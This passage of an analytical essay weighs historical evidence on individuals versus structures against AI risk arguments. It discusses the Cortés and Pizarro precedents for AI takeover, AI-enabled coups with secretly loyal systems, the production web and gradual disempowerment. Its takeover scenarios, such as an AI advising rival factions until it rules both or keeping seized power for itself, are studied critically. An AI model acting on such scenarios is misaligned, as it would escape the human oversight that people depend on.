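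A monarch one standard deviation more inbred than average left the state with about 5% less territory than it would otherwise have had, and scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower on ability. If inbreeding harmed states only by making rulers less able, dividing the first figure by the second gives the effect of ability. Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that each standard deviation of ability added 16% to a state's territory and 14% to its urban population. More capable rulers also fought fewer foreign wars and won a larger share of their battles.

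Where a parliament or other body substantially limited the monarch's power, ability made almost no difference. This agrees with what Jones and Olken found for modern autocrats, in a different period and with a different method.

The calculation fails if inbreeding weakened states in some other way, for example by leaving kings without heirs. Ottinger and Voigtländer found no sign that the effect came from how long rulers lived or how many children they had. The result is also more believable because Woods thought that marriages within successful families produced better rulers, so any bias in his grades should have favoured inbred rulers.

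In the results for territory, one king's gain is usually another's loss. If a clever king takes a province from a foolish neighbour, the abilities of both men have changed the map, but Europe may have had as many wars and deaths as it would have had under other kings. The study is therefore stronger evidence that rulers decided which states won than that they decided how violent Europe was.

### Average effects and rare catastrophes

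The strict structural view is very probably false for economic growth, the survival of autocracies and the borders of old monarchies, but it may be close to true for American mayors. These findings do not support the strong great-man view either, because leaders explain only a small part of the variation in growth, and most deaths of autocrats did not lead to democracy.

The studies provide much less evidence about disasters. Jones and Olken's estimate of 1.5 points is for the ordinary difference between one leader and the next, while a catastrophe may depend on one leader in hundreds. Economic growth is also a poor way to identify that leader. Germany's economy recovered quickly in Hitler's first years in power, so he would have looked successful in a study of growth that ended in 1938.

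The finding most likely to apply to disasters is that rulers' effects varied more where fewer people could stop them, since a ruler who can ruin an economy unopposed can probably also start a war unopposed. But this finding also rests on averages, and Easterly and Pennings's results make it less certain for modern states.

Suppose that one leader in 200 would start a catastrophic war that nobody else in the same position would start. Such leaders might cause most war deaths. Yet a random sample of 57 leaders would have a 75% chance of including none of them, and a researcher who studied what happened after the sampled leaders died would probably find no effect on war. The researcher would find the same thing if rivalry between states caused every catastrophic war, whoever was in charge. A sample would need 2,000 deaths in office to include ten such leaders on average, and the 130 countries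 that Jones and Olken studied had only 1,108 leaders in total between 1945 and 2000.

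## AI risk arguments that reason from powerful individuals

Writers on AI risk appeal to powerful individuals in two different arguments. In the first, an AI system that disobeys people gains power over a much larger society, as conquerors such as Hernán Cortés did. In the second, a would-be dictator becomes more powerful by using AI systems that obey him. The two arguments depend on different claims about the past.

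### Three conquerors

Daniel Kokotajlo compared AI systems to three early sixteenth-century conquerors in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), which he wrote for the research group AI Impacts. He offered the conquerors as counterexamples to some researchers' belief that an AI system could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined.

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people. Cortés took its emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, lost the city in 1520, and captured it the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting, and ruled through him and later through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque,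 usually with about a thousand soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from opponents who had more cannons than he did.

Better weapons explain part of the Europeans' success, but Kokotajlo doubted that they explain all of it. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo, who said he was not an expert, guessed that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for generations, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

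He concluded that an AI system might take over with advantages of a similar size. Better software for drones, cyberattacks and persuasion might be enough, without any new physical technology. The system might begin by advising one human faction against another and end up as the real ruler of both.

Kokotajlo's argument is not a great-man explanation. He rejected the idea that the conquerors were all simply brilliant commanders, because so much talent was unlikely to appear in one small region at one time. Historians have also questioned how exceptional Cortés was. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquest, including one by Stefan Rinke, who calls Cortés a "typical representative" of the minor nobles seeking their fortunes in the Americas. If another captain would have done much the same, Kokotajlo's argument is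 stronger, because a takeover would not require a rare genius.

The argument depends on the historical claim that small groups with modest advantages took control of far larger societies, and that those societies would probably have stayed independent for some time if the groups had never arrived.

### Allies, epidemics and kings

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises that Black and Indigenous allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors. Indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Dyck thinks even asking how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires is misleading. Peoples such as the Tlaxcalans fought the Aztecs for their own political reasons. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan.

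In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that conquest works by winning allies. A conqueror starts small, wins a battle, gains followers and uses them in the next battle. People join whichever claimant they expect others to obey. This explains well how a small force can matter, and Tlaxcala's history supports it, since the Tlaxcalans had resisted the Aztecs for decades without overthrowing them.

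But the invaders also had to gain power over their own allies, and Kokotajlo thought cunning only partly explained how they did. Their control was looser at first than the fall of a capital suggests. A commenter on the talk pointed out that the Spaniards initially worked through local elites and existing systems of tribute, and that Tlaxcala kept a favoured status.

Other critics attributed the conquests mostly to disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, and the Incas were already suffering from an epidemic when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, that Cortés had taken the emperor hostage before smallpox arrived, and that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. He added a caveat that small forces can succeed this way "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three histories of the conquests.

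How much a conquest shows about what a small force can do depends largely on how far an epidemic had damaged the defenders' ability to organise. Suppose a force faces an empire 10,000 times its size, and disease kills nine people in ten. The empire is still 1,000 times as large, so if its strength fell only in proportion, its defeat is nearly as surprising as before. But if the deaths destroyed the chain of command, the survivors may hardly have been able to resist, and the conquest is poor evidence. The fall of Tenochtitlan supports Kokotajlo's argument, because a large army defended the city through a siege of nearly three months. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, whose sons then fought a civil war over the succession, so the critics' caveat seems right in that case.

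The conquerors also had the support of kingdoms. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés and Pizarro did most of their conquering without help from home. Cortés was even defying the governor of Cuba, who sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. But Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army, so Spain's colonies did reinforce him, if unintentionally. Kokotajlo accepted that claiming to represent a great king may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro a hearing. Albuquerque was the Portuguese king's governor in India, but he still failed in 1513 to take Aden, which Portugal needed to close the Red Sea to rival traders.

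*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* offers a more structural account. The Aztecs might have defeated Cortés, but they had no realistic chance in the long run against a determined European campaign. Cortés attacked when he did because he did not want another European to get there first. The essay argues that competing AI systems might also attack too early, while they still needed human collaborators, and that people might defeat the first ones to try.

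Failed expeditions matter too. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men through Florida in 1528, and only four survived. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. One real success refutes the belief that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined, but three successes are weak evidence of how likely an AI takeover is without a count of the attempts.

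If these societies would have fallen at about the same time without the invaders, Kokotajlo would lose his counterexamples. A small force might still be able to take over, but people would have to base their arguments about AI takeover on what AI systems can do.

### A longer list of precedents

A 2026 catalogue of precedents extends this reasoning to thirteen ways superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might go wrong. Its examples of unequal power include the conquistadors, the Norman invasion of England, the Bolsheviks, the East India Company, Bismarck, Napoleon and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but employees and investors objected, and he returned within five days.

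The catalogue shows that at least part of a takeover story is realistic. It is much weaker evidence that the more capable side usually wins, because the cases were chosen after their outcomes were known. Bismarck appears in it as a strategist whose rivals could not stop him in practice, but Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed him in 1890.

The examples also support different kinds of explanation. Over several decades, the East India Company turned from a trading firm into a government with its own army and taxes, a process that did not obviously depend on any one person. Altman's employees and investors wanted him back largely because they had come to depend on him, so his return is better evidence of their dependence than of his superior planning. If none of these people or groups had owed their power to exceptional ability, the examples would be a much weaker warning about superior intelligence.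 Some would still show that people find it hard to remove something they rely on, which could happen with an AI system of ordinary ability.

### Whether power comes from individual intelligence

Many of these comparisons assume that a cleverer individual will end up with more power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that human power comes mainly from shared knowledge and coordination. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an American of average intelligence today can get drinks from across the ocean by relying on discoveries that many other people made and passed on.

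A system somewhat cleverer than any human should therefore not be expected to match what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace also doubts that intelligence generally outweighs other advantages, such as money, allies and legal rights. If AI systems have no rights and their owners collect what the systems earn, the owners will gain most of the power.

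Kokotajlo's cases fit this account quite well. The conquistadors inherited ships and steel from a society whose knowledge the Aztecs and Incas lacked. An AI system that learned from human writing would have no such monopoly, because its opponents could read the same writing. Its advantage would have to come from something else, such as speed or the ability of thousands of copies to work together.

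Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. Her objection is therefore a stronger argument against a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system than against a takeover by many systems. If she were wrong and individual intelligence did explain human power, a single cleverer system would be more worrying, but her points about ownership and legal rights would still apply.

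Defenders of the usual case for AI risk reply that developers will keep building more capable systems until one can overpower humanity. Sceptics answer that human defences will also improve, partly with help from other AI systems, so the level of capability needed for a takeover will keep rising. Which side is right depends largely on whether AI systems would cooperate against people or restrain one another.

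### Malevolent rulers

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) observe that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, such as Hitler, Mao and Stalin, were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They argue that such people could worsen conflicts between states and, with advanced technology, including AI and whole brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer), do permanent damage to humanity's future. They want to reduce the influence of malevolent people. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* suggests making "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office.

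A dictator can be involved in a catastrophe that would have happened without him, so Althaus and Baumann need the stronger claim that the likely replacements for Hitler, Stalin and Mao would have done much less harm. The evidence supports this claim for Hitler's part in the general war of 1939 and the Holocaust. There is also some evidence for it in the cases of Stalin and Mao. Nikolai Bukharin, one of Stalin's rivals, opposed forcing peasants onto collective farms, a policy that led to famine. Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, helped to reverse Mao's Great Leap Forward after it had caused an even larger famine.

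Althaus and Baumann also need to show that malevolent traits made the difference, which is harder. Hitler wanted land in the east because of a theory about race, and a sincere believer in the same theory might have started the same war without being a narcissist or a sadist. The reasoning can also be circular, since people call Stalin a psychopath partly because he had so many people killed. In a footnote to the Center on Long-Term Risk's edition of the essay, Althaus and Baumann accept that judging personalities is uncertain, especially those of people long dead.

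The benefit of screening out malevolent leaders depends heavily on what their replacements would do. Suppose malevolent leaders presided over 60% of all deaths in wars and massacres, screening would have kept a quarter of those leaders from power, and their replacements would have caused half as many deaths. If the leaders it caught were typical of the group, screening would have prevented 60% × 25% × 50%, or 7.5%, of the deaths. If the replacements would have caused just as many deaths, it would have prevented none.

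Even if no past dictator had made much difference, technology might let a future one do far more harm. The case for limiting every leader's power would also remain.

### Soldiers and officials who could refuse

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how technology could free a ruler from limits that have held back even dictators, who need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. Tolstoy similarly argued that Napoleon could not have fought without his corporals.

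Good historical evidence supports this part of the argument. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Many civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but the special forces they expected to storm the Russian parliament did not attack, and the coup collapsed.

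The rest of the argument is mostly conjecture. Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. Leaders would have to use these systems to replace enough of the people whose refusal could stop a coup. Governments might do this gradually to save money or act faster. Software cannot occupy a capital by itself, so the plotters would also need armed robots, or human troops willing to follow them.

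The systems would also have to obey the plotters rather than the law. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could make an AI workforce loyal only to the head of an institution, or give it a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. It is uncertain whether a secret loyalty could survive determined testing. A few senior people might also have exclusive access to the most capable systems, so that nobody else could defend themselves with comparable ones. Whether this happens depends on how far ahead the leading project is and how closely others watch it.

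Finally, someone would have to attempt a coup. *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the people most likely to do so, and warns that it could happen even in established democracies. Presidents and generals have staged many coups, but the idea that the head of an AI company might stage one is more speculative.

An invented example shows why replacing people with AI could matter. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each independently has an 80% chance of cooperating. The chance that all ten cooperate is about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace seven of them, the chance rises to about 51%. Real commanders do not decide independently, since each watches what the others do. If they would all cooperate or all refuse together, the chance would be 80% with either ten commanders or three, so replacing seven would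 make no difference.

The coup argument assumes that rulers have been restrained by their dependence on other people. This is close to a structural claim, and it can be true even if no past dictator was irreplaceable. Officials competed to anticipate Hitler's wishes, which is evidence that the restraint can be weak. If soldiers and officials had almost always obeyed, replacing them with machines would change little for someone already in command. But AI could still help people without an army, such as the leaders of an AI company, seize power.

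The ruler's character would probably matter more after such a coup than before it. In several of the statistical studies, rulers had larger effects where institutions restrained them less, although the evidence for modern states is mixed. Anyone who takes power in a coup has also escaped the vetting that Mukunda thought makes leaders alike. Althaus and Baumann's concern about malevolent people is therefore more serious if Davidson and colleagues are right.

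To reduce the danger, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier. Some of these measures could replace the check that human staff once provided by refusing orders. For example, a system that rejected illegal orders would hinder a coup, as the civil servants did when they refused to carry out Kapp's orders.

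In a coup of this kind, the AI systems would do what the people controlling them intended, so it is not a single-system risk, and somebody would have planned the outcome, so it is not a systemic risk either. But it could become a single-system catastrophe. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust the systems and could not easily use people to control them. If the systems had aims of their own, they could keep the power for themselves. A plotter who doubts their loyalty therefore has a reason not to try, as does a general who is unsure of his officers.

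## AI risk arguments that reason from structures

AI could do great harm without anyone misusing it and without any system failing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made this point in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, when most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, such as a terrorist fitting a drone with target-recognition software, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. These categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or the system fails. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to study the incentives and conditions behind that step as well.

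They compared the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. They argued that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same even if one actor behaved differently.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, a state might fear losing its weapons to a first strike and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. Any resulting war might involve no autonomous weapons. They admitted that nobody yet knew how plausible this scenario was.

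They also argued that incentives can contribute to what looks like a simple accident. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

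The Uber crash is good evidence that better vision software would not have been enough, but weaker evidence that anyone in the engineers' position would have done the same. Some of the pressure came from one executive's reported doubts, and a more cautious head of the unit might have left the brake on. Most accidents probably involve both carelessness and bad incentives. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later restatement written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, accepts that a category of risks with mainly structural causes would have vague boundaries.

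### Why groups adopt technologies they would rather refuse

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, had earlier tried to explain why groups find it so hard to refuse a useful technology. *Technological determinism* is a family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. When Dafoe published an article on the subject in 2015, scholars mostly used the term as a criticism. Many historians of technology had studied particular inventions closely, found people arguing and choosing at every stage, and concluded that the results could have been different.

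Dafoe noticed that scholars who studied events in detail tended to find people making choices, while those who studied whole centuries tended to find patterns nobody had chosen. He thought both could be right, just as wind explains the ripples on the sea and the Moon explains the tides. Finding choices in the details is therefore no reason to dismiss the long-run patterns.

Dafoe attributed the long-run patterns to military and economic competition. A group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if a rival gains an advantage by adopting it, the group must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to the rival. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled a saying that technology forces nobody to do anything and merely opens a door. He answered that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

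Dafoe's main case was Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the government gathered the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan largely avoided contact with the outside world for about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and Japan's new rulers set out to learn all they could about Western industry.

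Japan probably kept more guns than this account suggests, since farmers used them against wild animals and lords stored them in armouries. That hardly affects the argument, because nothing Japan had could match Perry's ships. But the case also shows how long a group can hold out, since Japan kept its policy for eight generations when competition was supposed to make that impossible eventually. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the sea gave Japan a freedom to choose that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had.

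Broader evidence also suggests that competition speeds up adoption. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that states adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by other states, and that the pressure to do so varies with the structure of the international system. *No True Scotland* argues against this view, citing premodern societies whose technology developed in surprisingly different directions. These cases show that several paths were possible, but they are only weak evidence against Dafoe's theory, which predicts more variety among societies that rarely met or fought.

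Military planners think similarly about AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and the weapons' speed gave them an advantage. If the adversaries' planners think the same, each side may build such weapons for fear that the other will, although both would prefer that nobody had them.

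Dafoe also thinks competition and falling costs largely determine when advances in AI arrive. The basic method for training neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to make it useful. Once they were, any doctoral student could experiment with the method, so somebody would soon have made the breakthrough. Like the argument from independent discovery, this is evidence that particular researchers are replaceable, but much weaker evidence about whether their replacements would take the same precautions.

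### The production web

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, described catastrophes of this kind in more detail in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause.

In one story, companies start using AI software that manages cash, staff and negotiations better than their managers do. Companies that automate more of their management decide faster and win business from those that automate less, until software makes almost every decision. The automated companies, in sectors such as materials, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing, trade mostly with one another. They form what Critch called a *production web*, which needs no input from companies outside it. For years people get richer, and few of them understand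 what the web is doing. By the time people agree that it is harming them, they depend on it too much to shut it down. The web gradually uses up things people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can survive.

Critch then retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and it ended the same way. He thought the same process, competitive pressure to produce, was at work in both versions. He called this an *agent-agnostic process* because it is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of the process". Wars and economies were his most obvious examples.

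Critch's claim has the same form as Engels's claim that, without Napoleon, another general would have become dictator of France. If one company in the web refused to automate, another would take its customers, and the process would continue. Critch has better grounds than Engels for expecting a replacement, because a market rewards whoever takes over the refusing company's business, and competitors who could do so usually already exist. Engels could only point to past cases in which a replacement had appeared.

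People might still be able to stop the process. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, explained that roles such as producer and consumer account for these outcomes better than particular companies do. He would look at whether a market has monopolies, unions and independent regulators, all of which people can change. If only one company gives up automation, it may lose its customers, whereas a law that limits automation in every company removes the advantage of automating more than competitors do.

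### Whether loyal AI systems would prevent it

The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed the production web with Critch in the comments on the post, and thought the companies' AI systems sounded misaligned. Later that year, on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he defined *intent alignment* to mean that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". An intent-aligned company could be fully automated, trade in the same network and produce just as efficiently, but it would be working for its shareholders, who need land and water. Christiano asked at what point such a company would start using its resources against them, and why it would aim to maximize production at all.

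Critch answered that selection would favour companies that pursue only more resources, since they would tend to outgrow companies that also pursue human ends, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano accepted that competition might push every company towards the most efficient investment, but pointed out that this does not determine what people do with the proceeds.

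They disagree largely about how much growth a company gives up by serving people. Suppose two companies start equally large. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a little on people and grows by 9%. After fifty years, the second still owns about 39% of their combined wealth. If serving people and supervising its systems cut its growth to 5%, it would own only about 9%. The second company could avoid part of this loss by reinvesting now and paying its shareholders later, which is why Christiano thought loyal systems could compete.

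Critch expected the supervision to be burdensome, because people who check on a fast system have to slow it down. Christiano replied that a system that takes your property and won't return it when asked is misaligned, even if you could have prevented the theft by checking on it every day. In his view, a company that people can control only by constantly checking on it is a failure of alignment research, not a separate kind of problem.

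Christiano's reply works well against the production web, in which the companies' owners die along with everyone else, but less well against an arms race. He agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining, and two states with perfectly loyal AI advisers might still fail to agree on a treaty and go to war. Making AI systems loyal to shareholders also doesn't protect people who own no shares.

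### How people could lose influence gradually

People who own little still have influence today because others need them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, fight and pay taxes. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these systems will no longer need people, and people's votes and complaints may have less influence.

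Kulveit and colleagues use *gradual disempowerment* to mean a slow loss of human influence, which they think could become permanent everywhere. In the economy, people would lose their jobs first and then their say in investment decisions. In culture, AI systems would produce much of what people read and watch, and some of it might exploit human weaknesses. In politics, an efficient AI-run bureaucracy might govern with little democratic participation. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits lobbying for fewer restrictions, and citizens who get their news and advice from AI systems may be slower to object.

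The argument for taking AI-enabled coups seriously also begins with rulers who no longer need soldiers and civil servants. But a coup requires somebody who wants power, while gradual disempowerment could happen just because companies and governments keep choosing the cheaper or faster option, even if every AI system does what its operators ask.

Oil-rich states offer some evidence about governments that do not need their citizens' work. Many political scientists have found that states that live on oil revenue tend to be less democratic, perhaps because rulers who don't depend on taxes have less reason to listen to taxpayers. This supports part of the mechanism, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build before they lose their bargaining power may protect them afterwards, at least for some decades. However, no oil state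 has been able to do without its people altogether.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed a different gradual path in 2025. She contrasted *decisive* catastrophes, such as a sudden AI takeover, with *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller harms build up. In her "perfect storm" scenario, AI assistants manipulate people, attackers use AI to carry out cyberattacks and create biological threats, surveillance erodes trust, automation unsettles the economy, and governments and companies infringe people's rights. Society could recover from any one of these harms, but together they weaken its ability to recover, until a further shock leads to an irreversible collapse.

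An invented example shows why risks that are modest separately can be serious in combination. Suppose a society faces five kinds of crisis, each with an independent 10% chance in a given year, and collapses if three or more happen in the same year. The chance of collapse that year is a little under 1%. If AI raises the chance of each crisis to 30%, the chance of collapse rises to about 16%. Tripling each risk therefore makes collapse about nineteen times as likely. The chance of collapse would be higher still if one crisis made the others more likely, as Kasirzadeh expects.

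Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with a society that has stopped working, while Kulveit's ends with one that may work very well but no longer serves people. Kasirzadeh's also includes plenty of deliberate wrongdoing, by hackers and repressive governments for example. It is still a structural explanation as long as catching any one wrongdoer would leave the combined risk about the same.

### Whether people would resist

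Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for leaving out human agency and conflict. He credits Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group with considering politics and culture as well as technology. But he thinks they remain technological determinists, because the societies in their scenarios slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition and feedback only makes things worse. He argues that people in real societies notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise, which can slow or reverse the process.

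Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He also cites the Writers Guild of America, which went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled professionals, and he thinks they may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

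Expectations can also change the outcome before the technology arrives. If depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could instead prevent the takeover by provoking enough opposition. Jedlička calls a break in social and political life caused by such expectations a *social singularity*, by analogy with the *technological singularity*, a point at which AI progress transforms everything. The social singularity could come first and prevent the technological one.

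Jedlička's historical examples are mixed evidence. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and textile manufacturers continued to mechanise. He accepts that such revolts often had only short-lived direct effects. The Swing Riots were more successful, since threshing machines were slow to return to some of the districts where labourers had destroyed them.

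The writers' strike was more successful. The 2023 contract prevents studios from treating AI-generated text as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. It also binds all the major studios, so complying doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. The writers won by changing the conditions of competition across the industry, which is compatible with Dafoe's theory. Their method would be harder to use between countries, where no single contract or court binds everyone.

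Kulveit and colleagues already partly answer Jedlička. They expect that a state with AI-enhanced security forces could hold off a revolution without relying on soldiers who might change sides. Jedlička notes this but thinks they treat conflict too briefly. The timing of any resistance therefore matters a great deal, because people can threaten to stop work only while employers and armies still need them. If the change is gradual enough, they may not see the danger until it is too late to use that threat.

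Defenders of the gradual accounts could also say that these accounts describe what will happen if nobody intervenes. A doctor who says that an untreated infection will kill a patient is not wrong if the patient takes antibiotics and survives. This is a fair defence of a warning, but anyone who forecasts that disempowerment is likely has to estimate how likely people are to resist and how often they would succeed. Jedlička has not provided such estimates either. He says his mechanisms make smooth disempowerment less likely, but also that social conflict could strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before a sudden revolt.

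Jedlička's strongest point may be that countries differ. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global, but the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI in very different ways. The EU has a tradition of protecting workers and might cushion the loss of jobs, while the Chinese Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI. If even one large region kept people in control, disempowerment would not be global. Dafoe's theory predicts that such a region would eventually fall behind and have to give way. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who argues from the image of the open door that people decide whether to go through, so the two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same image. They could test their disagreement by measuring how much a region loses by being cautious and how soon its rivals could take advantage.

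### How much one company could do

Dafoe believes that individuals can matter as well as competition. He told 80,000 Hours that in crises and other pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of "key individuals". He gave this as a reason for joining DeepMind, where he could advise its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg. He works for them, so his praise is weak evidence of their merits. But his view that individuals matter in crises is consistent with his theory, which concerns what survives over decades. A crisis may last only days, which is too short for someone who makes an unusual decision to lose out to competitors.

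The statistical studies that found weak effects for chief executives measured ordinary results such as investment and return on assets. They would have missed a decision to hold back a dangerous system because such decisions are rare, so their findings count less against him than they seem to.

How long an AI company acting alone can delay a dangerous system depends mostly on its lead over its rivals. Suppose a company would finish building such a system in January and its nearest rival would finish a similar one in July. A four-month pause would delay the system's arrival until May, but a year-long pause would delay it only until July, when the rival finishes. The company can therefore gain at most six months unless the rival also slows down. A company with no lead would achieve almost no delay, although the rival's system might be safer or more dangerous than its own.

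A pause would therefore show that a company has some discretion, but it might not change when the dangerous system arrives. That would depend on whether rivals slowed down too or used the time to catch up. The company's reasons also matter. If it stops after a serious accident because it expects lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, it is responding to incentives rather than resisting them. The evidence against Dafoe would be much stronger if a company kept to a long, expensive pause while a close competitor carried on and gained from it.

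A company's promise to pause is weaker evidence than an actual pause. If it promises to stop only when it is well ahead or when its rivals stop too, it is admitting that competition limits what it can do. An executive risks very little by publicly supporting a slowdown if nobody has to act on that support. Such statements can still help, because companies that would all prefer to go more slowly may not know that the others agree. To turn that shared preference into an agreement, they need a way to check compliance and penalise violations.

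Governments have sometimes managed this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed outside it by restricting trade with them in those chemicals. The missile treaty had no comparable penalty for leaving, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

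## What a settled view would imply for ranking AI risks

Suppose historians agreed one day that most of the worst disasters had depended on particular rulers. Someone who wanted to rank AI risks could then reason as follows:

1. Individuals caused most past catastrophes.
2. An AI system will be to future catastrophes what a powerful person was to past ones.
3. Single-system risk is therefore larger than systemic risk.

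If historians had agreed instead that structures caused most past catastrophes, the same reasoning would put systemic risk first.

Even a settled verdict would rest on few cases. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Events that killed 10% were about a tenth as common. If historians reclassified one of the 11, the share they attributed to individuals would change by nine percentage points.

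The comparison between an AI system and a powerful person is the weakest part of the argument, and historians cannot settle it because it is a claim about AI.

### Whether an AI system resembles a ruler

Writers who make the comparison often have a group rather than a person in mind. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, the 2026 catalogue that included Bismarck and Sam Altman, compares a superintelligence to the Normans who conquered England. It also cites the Scramble for Africa, in which several European states negotiated the division of the continent. The Normans were an army and the European powers were states, so a finding about individual rulers would not directly apply to either case. Rivalry between those states drove much of the Scramble, which arguably makes it a better precedent for systemic risk than for the risk from a single system with the wrong aims.

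An AI system also differs from a ruler in ways that affect how much it could do alone. An assassin can remove a ruler, but an AI system can run as thousands of copies, so destroying one need not remove the system. The copies start with the same aims, whereas a ruler's heir may want something different.

Rulers also need followers, as Tolstoy stressed. An AI system whose copies could do the work of soldiers and officials would need far fewer willing people. So even if no ruler ever did much alone, that would not show that an AI system couldn't.

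AI systems may also differ from people in ability by much more than people differ from one another. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) raises this doubt about comparing AI with intelligent species, because superhuman AI might differ in kind from all of them, including humans. The doubt applies at least as strongly to comparing AI with rulers, who have all been human.

On the other hand, today's AI systems depend on people more completely than any ruler did. They can do nothing without computers in data centres that people build, power and repair, whereas a deposed king can cross a border and raise an army. This dependence restrains a system only as long as people can tell that something is wrong and are willing to switch it off.

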